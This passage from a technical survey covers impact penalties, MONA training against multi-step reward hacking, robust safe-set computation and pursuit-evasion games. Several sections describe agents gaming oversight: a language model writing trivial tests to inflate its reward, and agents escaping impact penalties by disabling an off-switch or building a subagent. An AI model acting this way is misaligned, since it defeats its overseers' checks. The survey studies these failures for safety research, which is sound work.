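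Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world for each of the first two problems. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state is out of reach, so a penalty based on that state can lead the agent to take the dish off the belt. In the other, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase incurs a penalty at every step under the inaction baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

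The experimenters scored behaviour from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible) and averaged the scores over 20 runs. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi task and 0.98 in the vase task. Several penalties with the wrong baseline scored 0, so they made a mostly harmless agent worse. Stepwise inaction worked well in both tasks because each action incurs its penalty only once. These results slightly overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the experimenters chose the β for each penalty that gave the best true performance, which a designer usually can't measure.

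The measure of deviation matters too. If d only records whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this to *attainable utility preservation*. They give the agent a list of auxiliary reward functions and a penalty of

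sum over i of |Q_i(x, u) − Q_i(x, do nothing)|,

where Q_i(x, u) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th function after taking action u. They then divide the penalty by a scaling factor. The auxiliary functions need not describe anything the designer cares about. In the grid worlds, five randomly generated ones were enough, apparently because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

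Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### Damage that arrives later

If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, just as if the agent had done nothing. By the time it breaks, the do-nothing baseline starts from a state in which the vase is already on the belt. The vase therefore breaks in the baseline too, and the agent is never penalised for it.

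In a numerical example from Turner and colleagues, a task ends in shutdown unless the agent disables an off-switch within the first two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because the calculation assumes that the agent will disable the switch on the next step to pursue the auxiliary reward. The penalty is the difference between these two values, which is 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actual shutdown. The model-free version of their agent failed this task for that reason.

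The usual fix is to run *inaction rollouts*, which simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. One rollout starts from the state after the action and the other from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first, so the action that put it on the belt incurs the penalty.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment, which misses any damage after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step and weight the difference k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. Lasting damage that appears after k steps incurs γ^k of the full penalty, so damage in the distant future is still barely penalised, like late costs in a discounted CMDP. Computing the rollouts also requires a model of the environment, and the experiments used a perfect one.

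Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where letting go of the controls at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no extra damage compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalised for it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but they note that this is hard to define without knowing the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility preservation, replaces inaction with a designated baseline action, which allows a better baseline but still requires someone to choose it.

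### Acting through a second agent

In a series of posts in February 2020, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that these penalties cover only what one particular agent does or could do. That agent could build a second agent and then stay inactive. Under stepwise inaction, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, whatever the second agent does, so only the steps that create the second agent can incur a penalty. Armstrong concludes in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this defeats every penalty that uses the stepwise baseline.

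Inaction rollouts help here because they include what the second agent does while the first does nothing. According to *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the comparison then works much like the inaction baseline from the moment the second agent exists. That baseline still restrains the second agent, but less than the designer intended. A penalty meant to stop an agent from gaining the power to do something may only stop the two agents from actually doing it.

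Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures* that creating a subagent undermines attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability, because attainable utility preservation was meant to limit the agent's power. Relative reachability is meant to keep many states within reach, and a subagent doesn't undo that.

A penalty based on what an agent could do later becomes smaller if the agent restricts its own future choices, so the problem can arise without a second agent. Armstrong's grid-world examples, worked out by hand, show that the penalties permit this behaviour, but not how often a trained agent would find it.

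### Plans whose steps each look acceptable

A reviewer who scores actions one at a time can approve every step of a plan that they would reject as a whole. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls reward hacking multi-step when the high total depends on at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such plans because it credits early actions with the rewards that follow. Scoring every step doesn't prevent this if training still maximises the sum of the scores.

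Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

(reward for this step) + (approval for this step),

with no credit for later rewards. The approval is the reviewer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. It has to come from the reviewer's foresight and not from observing what the action led to.

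The controllers in the braking example crashed because they looked only a few steps ahead. MONA also shortens the agent's horizon, but the reviewer looks further ahead. The agent can still learn long plans, but mainly ones whose steps make sense to the reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a poor action look good.

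### The code-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short Python problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. They trained it ten times with each method. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests for a problem, and a fixed copy of the model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, the model wrote a solution and received a reward equal to the share of its own tests that the solution passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the solution.

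Suppose, for illustration, that varied tests score 1.0 and trivial ones 0.8. Writing trivial tests then lowers the first step's reward by 0.02. If it raises the share of tests passed from 70% to 100%, it increases the second step's reward by 0.30. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two changes together and so favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on the loss of 0.02.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten tests used a list that was already in order, and the agent's solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more training reward, but MONA's solutions did better on tests the agent had not written. Both methods used the same scores, so the difference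 comes from whether later rewards count towards earlier actions.

The set-up was artificial in ways that affect the result. The experimenters told the model that it was a "bad programmer", because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. The length penalty also slightly favoured the wrong solution, since returning the list unsorted saved eight characters, which raised the reward by 0.016.

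The scorer probably helped MONA as well. In *43*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research (Filan, 2025), MONA co-developer David Lindner said he thought the scorer also gave somewhat higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although it was told to judge correctness. If it had judged correctness alone, trivial tests would have scored as well as good ones, and MONA would have given the agent no reason to avoid them. The team did not run that version. Lindner argued in defence that a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests odd, even without seeing what they were for.

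### Where the approval comes from

MONA loses its advantage when the approval depends on outcomes. In a second experiment, the agent was supposed to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality, which the task was designed to make a perfect predictor of the correct answer. The best possible score without nationality was 0.4 out of 1. MONA scored about that, while ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the reviewer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task, and the MONA agent's decisions came to depend on nationality too.

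A reviewer's foresight can also let outcomes affect the reward. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a reviewer who imagines the future and likes the result may reward the first step of a harmful plan. In the interview, Filan narrowed this to a reviewer who can predict that a plan will succeed but not that it will succeed by bad means. A reviewer who foresees neither has no reason to reward the first step, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner accepted this but thought that a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to foresee only its success. He agreed that this is more likely when the approval comes from a prediction market, where some traders may foresee the high reward without anyone asking how it comes about.

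MONA also doesn't prevent harmful steps that are rewarded immediately. The file-deleting agent earns its reward with each deletion, so an agent that ignores the future would also delete 1% each time, unless the reviewer foresees the cumulative harm and withholds approval.

### The cost in capability, and a partial replication

An agent trained with MONA will probably not learn good plans that its reviewer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. MONA can still do better than imitating an expert. If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to collect from the next state onward, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert from every state.

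In 2025 the MONA team advised against using the method on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. Lindner said the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, followed up the third of the original experiments. In this grid world, the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. The unwanted strategy is to block the camera and push in both boxes. Farquhar and colleagues had found that agents used this strategy more often as their horizon was lengthened, and that MONA could train an agent out of it. Heath confirmed the main contrast from their released data, without repeating the full training, and then replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples.

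| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval prevents reward hacking, because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to hack the reward.

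## Safety as a game against the environment

The environment can also put the agent in danger, and the designer rarely knows in advance how. A drone's designer may know that gusts stay below 10 m/s, but not when they will come or from which direction. The standard approach is still to do what Bertsekas and Rhodes did in 1971 and treat the environment as an opponent that chooses the most harmful disturbance d within the known limits at every step.

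Sometimes the opponent represents another decision-maker, who may not be hostile. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart, and treats one as the agent and the other as the disturbance. Chases, in which the opponent is trying to catch the agent, have their own theory. More often, the opponent represents wind, worn brakes or errors in the designer's model.

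### One policy against every disturbance

Let f(x, u, d) be the next state after action u and disturbance d. A state x is in the *robust feasible set* if

there is an agent policy such that, for every opponent policy and every step t ≥ 0, g(x_t) ≥ 0 when the run starts at x.

In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) call the order of these conditions crucial, because a single agent policy has to work against every opponent. Suppose a pedestrian in front of a car may jump left or right, and the driver has to swerve before seeing which. Each jump has a swerve that avoids the pedestrian, but no swerve is safe against both. If the definition began with "for every opponent policy there is an agent policy", it would count this state as safe.

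A system with a single number as its state is enough to show how this works:

x' = 2x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 1 and the constraint |x| ≤ 1.

Here x' is the next state, and x could be the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart. Without correction or wind, the tilt doubles at every step. The agent adds a correction u, and gusts of wind add d. The safety margin is g(x) = 1 − |x|. Without gusts, the agent can hold any tilt steady by choosing u = −x, so every state in the constraint set is feasible.

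Because a policy reacts to the state, it can keep the agent safe in cases where a fixed list of actions can't. If gusts can reach 0.4, any fixed list can fail within two steps. The effect of the first gust doubles to 0.8 and the second adds 0.4, so the tilt can end up 1.2 away from its planned value in either direction. An agent that reacts to the tilt can stay safe forever from any state with |x| ≤ 0.6, as the following method shows.

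### Computing the set backwards

The method starts with the constraint set and removes states until only the robust feasible set is left:

1. Let C_0 be the constraint set.
2. Let C_(k+1) contain the states in C_0 that have an action u for which f(x, u, d) lies in C_k for every allowed d.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set stops changing.

*Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) credits this procedure to Bertsekas. The set C_k contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe for at least k more steps, so the sets can only shrink as k grows. If any C_k is empty, the agent cannot stay safe indefinitely from any state.

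Suppose gusts can reach 0.5. From x = 0.75, the agent's best correction is u = −1, which brings the tilt to 0.5, and the worst gust then takes it to exactly 1. From any larger tilt, the worst gust causes an immediate violation. C_1 is therefore the set of states with |x| ≤ 0.75. Repeating the calculation with 0.75 in place of 1 gives 0.625, then 0.5625, and so on. Each new radius is halfway between the previous one and 0.5, so the radii approach 0.5 but never reach it.

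From x = 0.7, the worst gusts take the tilt to 0.9 and then to 1.3, even if the agent corrects as hard as it can. A one-step check therefore accepts this state, but a two-step check rejects it. In this system, a check of any length accepts some states that a longer check rejects. For example, a tilt of 0.501 passes every check of up to eight steps but fails a nine-step check.

### The same computation with margins

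Instead of sorting states into safe and unsafe ones, the computation can keep track of the margin. It starts with V_0(x) = g(x) and repeats

V_(k+1)(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V_k(f(x, u, d)) }.

For each action, the opponent picks the disturbance that leads to the lowest value. The agent then picks the action with the best worst-case value. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that value and the current margin, so a violation now still counts even if the agent recovers later. V_k(x) is therefore the smallest margin within k steps when both sides play optimally, and C_k is the set of states where V_k(x) is at least zero.

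When further rounds change nothing, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *Isaacs equation*, after Rufus Isaacs, who pioneered the theory of such games. The robust feasible set contains the states with V(x) ≥ 0. Taking the maximizing action in each state gives the agent a fallback policy. The table shows V_k for the pole with gusts of up to 0.5.

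| Starting tilt | Margin now | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps | Within 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

A high value does not always mean a state is far from danger. In this example V is 0.5 in every state with |x| ≤ 0.5, including those at the edge, and falls without limit just outside. Hsu and colleagues note that engineers usually require V to be slightly above zero, to allow for numerical errors and delays. Here that would add no protection, since even a threshold of 0.5 would exclude no more states.

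### Stopping after finitely many rounds

If there are only finitely many states, each round before the last removes at least one, so the computation must end. With continuous states it may go on forever, as it does for the pole. Rungger and Tabuada point out that if it is stopped early, in general no policy can keep the system safe forever from every state in the set reached so far. For the pole, the tilt 0.55 is in C_3, but from there the worst gust takes the tilt to at least 0.6, which is outside C_3.

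Their remedy is to keep a state at each round only if the agent could hold the next state inside the current set even if the disturbance were larger by a margin ρ. They prove that the computation can stop once a round moves the edge of the set by no more than ρ, and that the agent can then stay inside the resulting set forever. For the pole with gusts of up to 0.4 and ρ = 0.05, the radii are 1, 0.775, 0.663, 0.606 and 0.578. The last change is smaller than 0.05, so the computation can stop after four rounds, with a guarantee that the agent can stay within |x| ≤ 0.578 forever. The true limit is 0.6.

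With gusts of up to 0.5, this remedy finds no set, because the pole cannot withstand any extra disturbance. Rungger and Tabuada offer a second method for such cases that produces a slightly too large set. An agent can stay in this set forever if the designer slightly relaxes the constraint and the limits on the agent's actions. The designer can make this relaxation as small as they like, but a smaller one requires more computation.

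### How much disturbance an agent can survive

Let D be the largest possible gust. For the pole, the robust feasible set is |x| ≤ 1 − D if D ≤ 0.5, and empty otherwise. Wherever the agent aims, a gust can move the tilt by up to D, so any set the agent can stay in must have a radius of at least D. The limit on the agent's corrections also means the radius can be at most 1 − D. Both conditions can hold only if D ≤ 0.5.

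The set therefore vanishes suddenly. At D = 0.5 its radius is still 0.5, but at D = 0.51 the opponent can force a violation from every state within six steps. A five-step check would miss this because it still accepts tilts of up to about 0.506.

Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derived formulas for a disturbance size beyond which no policy can keep a linear system within its constraints. For unstable systems, they found, this size depends mainly on how fast deviations grow when the agent does nothing. The pole fits this pattern, since the largest survivable gust would be 1/a if the tilt grew by a factor a > 1 at each step instead of doubling. They also apply their results to an attacker who tampers with control signals. If the attacker can make large enough changes, the operator cannot keep the system safe even after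 detecting the attack.

Larger disturbances also leave the agent less freedom to do its task. To stay safe forever, the agent must choose u so that |2x + u| ≤ 1 − 2D. When the pole is upright, the agent can choose any action if there are no gusts, but only actions between −0.2 and 0.2 if gusts can reach 0.4. At D = 0.5, the only action that keeps the agent safe is u = −2x, so it has no freedom left to pursue its task. Setting D too high therefore reduces the reward the agent can earn or leaves no safe states at all, while setting it too low lets real gusts exceed D, in which case the safety guarantee no longer holds.

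### Who moves first

In the Isaacs equation, the minimum over d comes after the maximum over u, so the opponent chooses d after seeing the agent's action. Bansal and colleagues explain that this order makes sense even when the disturbance is only wind, which doesn't have to react to the agent. Among all possible gusts, one will be the worst for the action the agent has chosen, and a guarantee has to cover that gust too.

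An agent that measures the gust before correcting for it is in a better position. Its recursion has the two operations in the opposite order:

V(x) = min{ g(x), min over d of max over u of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

Whether the agent acts before or after the gust can determine whether it can stay safe. Suppose gusts can reach 0.8. If the agent has to act first, the best it can do is aim for a tilt of zero, and the gust takes the tilt to 0.8. On the next step, full correction brings it to 0.6, and another gust takes it to 1.4. The agent loses from every state within two steps.

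If the agent sees each gust before acting, it only needs to correct for that gust. From a tilt of 0.2, a gust of 0.8 would take the tilt to 1.2, and full correction brings it back to 0.2. The radii in the backward computation are now 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, approaching 0.2, and the agent can stay safe forever when |x| ≤ 0.2.

Published terms and definitions don't always make clear whether the agent or the disturbance goes first. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) uses *discriminating kernel* for the set in which the agent can see the current disturbance before acting, and *leadership kernel* for the set in which it can't. For the pole with gusts of up to 0.8, the discriminating kernel in this sense is |x| ≤ 0.2 and the leadership kernel is empty. Rungger and Tabuada, however, use "discriminating kernel" for the set in which the agent acts first. Trodden and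 colleagues assume that the agent doesn't know the current disturbance, but their formal definition lets it choose its actions after seeing the entire sequence of disturbances. Their recursion has the correct order, with the agent acting first.

### When the order makes no difference

For gusts of up to 0.5, both orders give the pole the same robust feasible set, |x| ≤ 1 − D. At the edge of the set the agent has to correct as hard as it can, so knowing the worst gust in advance would not change its action. In general, the order does not matter when the max-min and min-max in the two recursions are equal.

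This is much more common in continuous time. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) explains that an agent watching the state continuously notices the effect of a disturbance at once and can respond arbitrarily fast. Going first is then only a slight disadvantage. The usual formulation lets the opponent react to the agent's current and past actions, but not to its future ones.

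The Isaacs equation becomes a partial differential equation in continuous time, where f is the rate of change of the state:

min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0.

The vector ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so the last term is the rate at which motion through the state space changes V. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, note that the order in which the agent and opponent choose doesn't matter if f is the sum of a part that depends on u and a part that depends on d. The last term then splits into a part that the agent maximises and a part that the opponent minimises, and neither player needs to know what the other has chosen.

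The pole also adds u and d, yet the order mattered there. The reason is the length of the step. During a long step, a gust can carry the tilt right across the safe set before the agent can respond. Dividing each step into shorter ones of length h gives

x' = x + h(x + u + d),

which is the original system when h = 1. With gusts of up to 0.8, an agent that acts first now has to absorb a push of only 0.8h before it can correct again. A safe set of radius 0.2 has room for this if h ≤ 0.25. An agent that acts at least four times per original step therefore does as well as one that sees every gust in advance. Faster reactions can replace foresight here.

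Faster reactions don't help when the effect of an action depends on the disturbance. Suppose a transmitter and a jammer each choose one of two radio channels, and the link fails whenever they choose the same one. Whoever chooses second wins, no matter how quickly they take turns. If the transmitter chose at random and the jammer couldn't see the result, the link would work half the time, which may be useful but doesn't guarantee safety.

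*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrects earlier work on the edge of the safe set in continuous time. When V(x) is exactly zero, either the agent or the disturbance may win unless certain conditions hold. In one example, the agent must avoid a single point, and the disturbance can push left or right at full strength but cannot stay still. The agent waits to see which way it drifts and then pushes the same way, so it always misses the point, even though the starting state is unsafe under the standard theorem. The theorem holds if the disturbance can also produce every intermediate push and the failure set includes its boundary. Hirsch and colleagues say that this need not worry practitioners for now, and a small safety margin would cover such cases anyway.

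### An agent that cannot see the whole state

The analysis so far assumes that the agent knows x exactly. Hsu and colleagues state this assumption, but it often fails in practice because sensors are imprecise and other drivers' intentions can't be observed. An agent with incomplete information needs an action that is safe in every state it might be in, and there may be no such action even if each of those states is safe on its own. For the pole with gusts of up to 0.4, the only safe action is u = −1 at x = 0.6 and u = 1 at x = −0.6, so an agent that doesn't know which way the pole is leaning has no action that is safe in both states.

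Small measurement errors can be just as serious. Suppose the agent's reading of the tilt can be wrong by up to e. This error doubles with the tilt in the next step, so the agent can miss the tilt it aims for by up to 2e + D. Since the safe radius is 1 − D, the agent can stay safe only if 2e + D ≤ 1 − D, which means e ≤ 0.5 − D. With gusts of up to 0.4, it can tolerate errors of up to 0.1 without losing any safe states, but with larger errors no state is safe. With gusts of up to 0.5, it cannot tolerate any error.

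The backward computation still works in principle, but it has to treat each set of states that the agent might be in as a single state. A set is safe if one action leads only to safe sets, whatever the disturbance and the next reading are. The number of non-empty sets grows very quickly, from 1,023 for 10 states to about 10³⁰ for 100 states. Treating measurement errors as part of the disturbance takes less computation. This is safe if the limits on the disturbance are wide enough, but it may make the agent too cautious.

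### Why grids stop at five or six dimensions

For the pole, each set in the computation is an interval, so one number describes it. Other systems can have safe sets of almost any shape. The usual numerical method therefore stores V at every point of a grid over the state space. With N points along each of n dimensions, it has to repeatedly update Nⁿ values.

Hsu and colleagues computed such a grid for a small race car with five state variables: two for position, and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. The grid had about 91 million values, or only about 39 points per dimension on average, and took up 0.7 GB. At the same resolution, a sixth dimension would raise the total to 28 GB and a seventh to about 1.1 TB. Doubling the resolution of the five-dimensional grid would multiply its size by 32.

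Even with better hardware, the number of dimensions that grid methods can handle has grown slowly. Kaynama and colleagues wrote in 2013 that these methods usually handled fewer than four, and Hsu and colleagues put the maximum at six a decade later. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a much faster program for graphics processors, which solves a four-dimensional problem with 31 points per dimension in 16 milliseconds. A robot could use it to recompute its safe set continually as the wind or the obstacles change, whereas earlier systems typically spent minutes or hours on one solution and then reused it.

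However, each added dimension still multiplies the computation by 31, the number of grid points per dimension. At the same speed per grid point, five dimensions would take half a second, six would take 15 seconds, and the twelve dimensions of a typical quadrotor model would take over 400 years. These figures are optimistic, since the program is fast partly because its grids are small enough to fit in the processor's fastest memory.

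Larger systems need a different representation or a simpler problem. For linear systems, Kaynama and colleagues replaced the grid with collections of ellipsoids and computed a safe set for a twelve-dimensional quadrotor model in wind. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions, but the method finds only part of the true safe set. Neural networks can approximate V for much larger nonlinear systems, such as the 36-dimensional simulated four-legged robot that Oh and colleagues used, but the approximation alone does not guarantee safety.

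Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, reduce the number of dimensions by treating some state variables as disturbances. For the race car, this could mean dropping the steering angle from the state and assuming that the opponent can set it to any possible value at any moment. They prove that every state this method classifies as safe is safe. But each variable given to the opponent strengthens the disturbance, and the pole example shows that a slightly stronger disturbance can leave no safe states.

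## Pursuit and evasion

A chase has a real opponent, whereas wind has no goal and is treated as an opponent only as a precaution. A *pursuer* tries to catch an *evader*, whose safety constraint is to stay uncaught. The evader's safety margin g(x) is the distance between the two players minus the *capture radius*, the distance at which the evader counts as caught.

This constraint holds at every step until the catch, so a monitor that checks it after each step gives the same result whether the evader is about to be caught or will escape forever. The winner depends on the terrain and on how fast each player can move and how sharply each can turn, but the constraint includes none of these factors.

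### A chase on a graph

In a simple pursuit game, five points numbered 1 to 5 lie in a row, with a link between each point and the next. The pursuer starts at 1 and the evader at 5. They take turns, pursuer first, and a player may stay put or move along one link. The pursuer moves to 2, 3 and 4 while the evader waits at 5. The evader passes a check after each of these three moves, and the pursuer catches it on the fourth. The evader cannot last longer by playing differently.

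Adding a link between 2 and 5 changes the outcome, because points 2, 3, 4 and 5 now form a ring. The pursuer first moves to 2, next to the evader, but the evader then moves to 4, on the opposite side of the ring. After that, whenever the pursuer moves along the ring, the evader can move to the point opposite the pursuer, so it can escape forever. Adding any of the other five possible links helps the pursuer.

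| Added link | Result from the same start |
|---|---|
| None | Catch on the fourth move |
| 1–3, 2–4 or 3–5 | Catch on the third move |
| 1–4 | Catch on the second move |
| 1–5 | Catch on the first move |
| 2–5 | No catch, ever |

The distance between the players doesn't show who is winning. On the row, the evader has already lost after the pursuer's first move, even though it is three links away. On the ring, the pursuer can end every move next to the evader and never catch it.

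The evader can escape forever on any ring of four or more points, unless it starts next to the pursuer and the pursuer moves first. The link between 1 and 5 also makes a ring of all five points, but it puts the two players next to each other. The same link would have let the evader escape if it had started at 3.

Graph theorists call this game cops and robbers, and they know which graphs let a single pursuer win. A point is a *corner* if some other point is within one move of it and of all its neighbours. A pursuer at that other point can catch an evader at the corner whatever the evader does next. On a finite connected graph, one pursuer can win from every start if deleting corners one at a time can reduce the graph to a single point. Otherwise, the evader can escape from at least some starts. A row can be reduced this way because it always has a corner at each end, but a ring of four has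 no corners to delete.

The backward computation from the previous section also gives the answer if the state consists of every player's position. A graph with 1,000 points has a million states with one pursuer and a billion with two.

### The homicidal chauffeur

On open ground, a fast pursuer can lose because it cannot turn sharply enough. Rufus Isaacs posed the standard example in 1951, in which a driver tries to run over a pedestrian who is slower than the car but can change direction instantly. *Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Patsko and Turova, 2011) describes it as one of the best-known model problems in the theory of pursuit-evasion games. *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* (Becker and Garcia, 2018) offers an interactive version in which the reader steers the pedestrian.

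Let the car have speed v and minimum turning radius R, and let the pedestrian have speed w, which is less than v. Only their relative position matters, so suppose the pedestrian is x_1 metres ahead of the car and x_2 metres to its left. Then

dx_1/dt = −v + w cos u + (v/R) d x_2

dx_2/dt = w sin u − (v/R) d x_1.

The pedestrian is the agent, and u is the direction they run, measured from the car's heading. The driver's steering is the disturbance d, which ranges from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left). The terms with d appear because turning the car changes the pedestrian's position relative to it. The driver wins when the distance between them, √(x_1² + x_2²), falls to the capture radius ℓ.

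A pedestrian who simply runs away will lose, because the car is faster. Their only chance is to let the car come close and then dash sideways. While the car turns through an angle θ to follow, it moves sideways by R(1 − cos θ). In the same time the pedestrian runs γRθ, where γ = w/v is the speed ratio. The pedestrian's sideways lead is therefore

R(γθ − 1 + cos θ).

The lead grows at first, because the car begins with no sideways motion, and shrinks once the car has turned far enough. It is largest when sin θ = γ, where it equals

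R(γ arcsin γ + √(1 − γ²) − 1).

If this number is greater than ℓ, the pedestrian can wait until the car is γR away, run at a right angle to its path, and repeat this each time the car returns. If the number is smaller than ℓ, the driver can win from any starting position.

For a car at 10 m/s with a turning radius of 10 m and a pedestrian at 5 m/s, the largest lead is 1.28 m. To get it, the pedestrian has to dash when the car is 5 m away, and the car passes about half a second later. Halving the pedestrian's speed reduces the lead to 0.31 m, because the lead is roughly proportional to the square of the speed ratio γ when γ is small.

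With a capture radius ℓ of 1 m, this pedestrian can escape from some starting positions but not others. The boundary between them, which Isaacs called the *barrier*, consists of two curves that start at the sides of the capture circle and meet about 2.7 m in front of the car. The driver can force a catch if the pedestrian starts inside the barrier, but a pedestrian who starts outside it can always escape. If the chase starts exactly on the barrier and both play perfectly, the car passes the pedestrian at a distance of exactly ℓ. A pedestrian 2.6 m straight ahead is well outside the capture radius, but the driver can catch them in about a third of a second. A pedestrian 3 m straight ahead can avoid capture forever.

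If the capture radius is 1.5 m instead, the two curves no longer meet and the robust feasible set is empty. A pedestrian who starts a kilometre ahead of the car and runs straight away from it passes every check for more than three minutes, even though the car could already force a capture before the first check.

### The game of two vehicles

An evader that also has a limited turning rate must start its escape earlier. In general, this game depends on the ratio of the vehicles' speeds and the ratio of the capture radius to each vehicle's turning radius. For identical vehicles, *The Game of Two Identical Cars* reduces these to a single ratio, the capture radius divided by the shared turning radius.

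Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, used this game to test their program for computing unsafe regions on a grid, because an exact solution was available for comparison. They put the evader at the origin. The pursuer is x_1 ahead of it and x_2 to its left, and x_3 is the difference between their headings:

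dx_1/dt = −v_e + v_p cos x_3 + u x_2

dx_2/dt = v_p sin x_3 − u x_1

dx_3/dt = d − u.

Here v_e and v_p are the speeds of the evader and the pursuer, and u and d are their turning rates. *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) uses a test in which both speeds are 5, both turning rates lie between −1 and 1, and the capture radius is 5. The tightest turn of either vehicle therefore also has a radius of 5.

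The unsafe region extends far in front of the evader but hardly behind it. A pursuer 5.1 units directly behind, facing the same way, can never catch an evader that drives straight, because both move at the same speed. A pursuer 15 units ahead and facing the evader can always catch it by mirroring its turns. The evader cannot turn sideways without first moving at least 5 units forward, and the mirroring pursuer moves just as far toward it, which leaves a gap of at most 5 units. A monitor that measures only distance would rate the second situation as much safer.

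Mitchell found that the region stops growing after about 2.6 time units. If the pursuer cannot force a catch in that time, it cannot force one at all, so a check over this horizon is equivalent to an infinite one. A check over one time unit would approve the head-on state at a distance of 15 units, because an evader that turns hard can avoid being caught for that long.

As in the Isaacs equation, a catch has to count even if the evader then escapes before the horizon ends. Mitchell and colleagues ensure this in their proof by letting the pursuer freeze the motion at any moment.

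The program's average error was under 3% of a grid cell, and its largest was about one cell, when checked against about 240,000 exact points on the edge of the region. The error can go in either direction, so the program may label a thin layer of unsafe states as safe. A safety margin of one or two cells would probably prevent this.

They then applied the method to air traffic, using the required separation of five nautical miles as the capture radius. They solved the game twice for each pair of aircraft, with each as the pursuer in turn, and flagged a conflict if either was inside the other's unsafe region. In about 1,600 cases from a control centre in California, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. It could have raised many more, because it assumes that one aircraft is trying to collide with the other, which pilots don't do.

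The guarantee covers any turns the other aircraft might make, as long as both fly level at constant speed. The controller resolved one flagged conflict by telling one aircraft to descend. The model does not include descents, so an aircraft can be in the model's unsafe region and still be able to escape.

### What a test opponent can show

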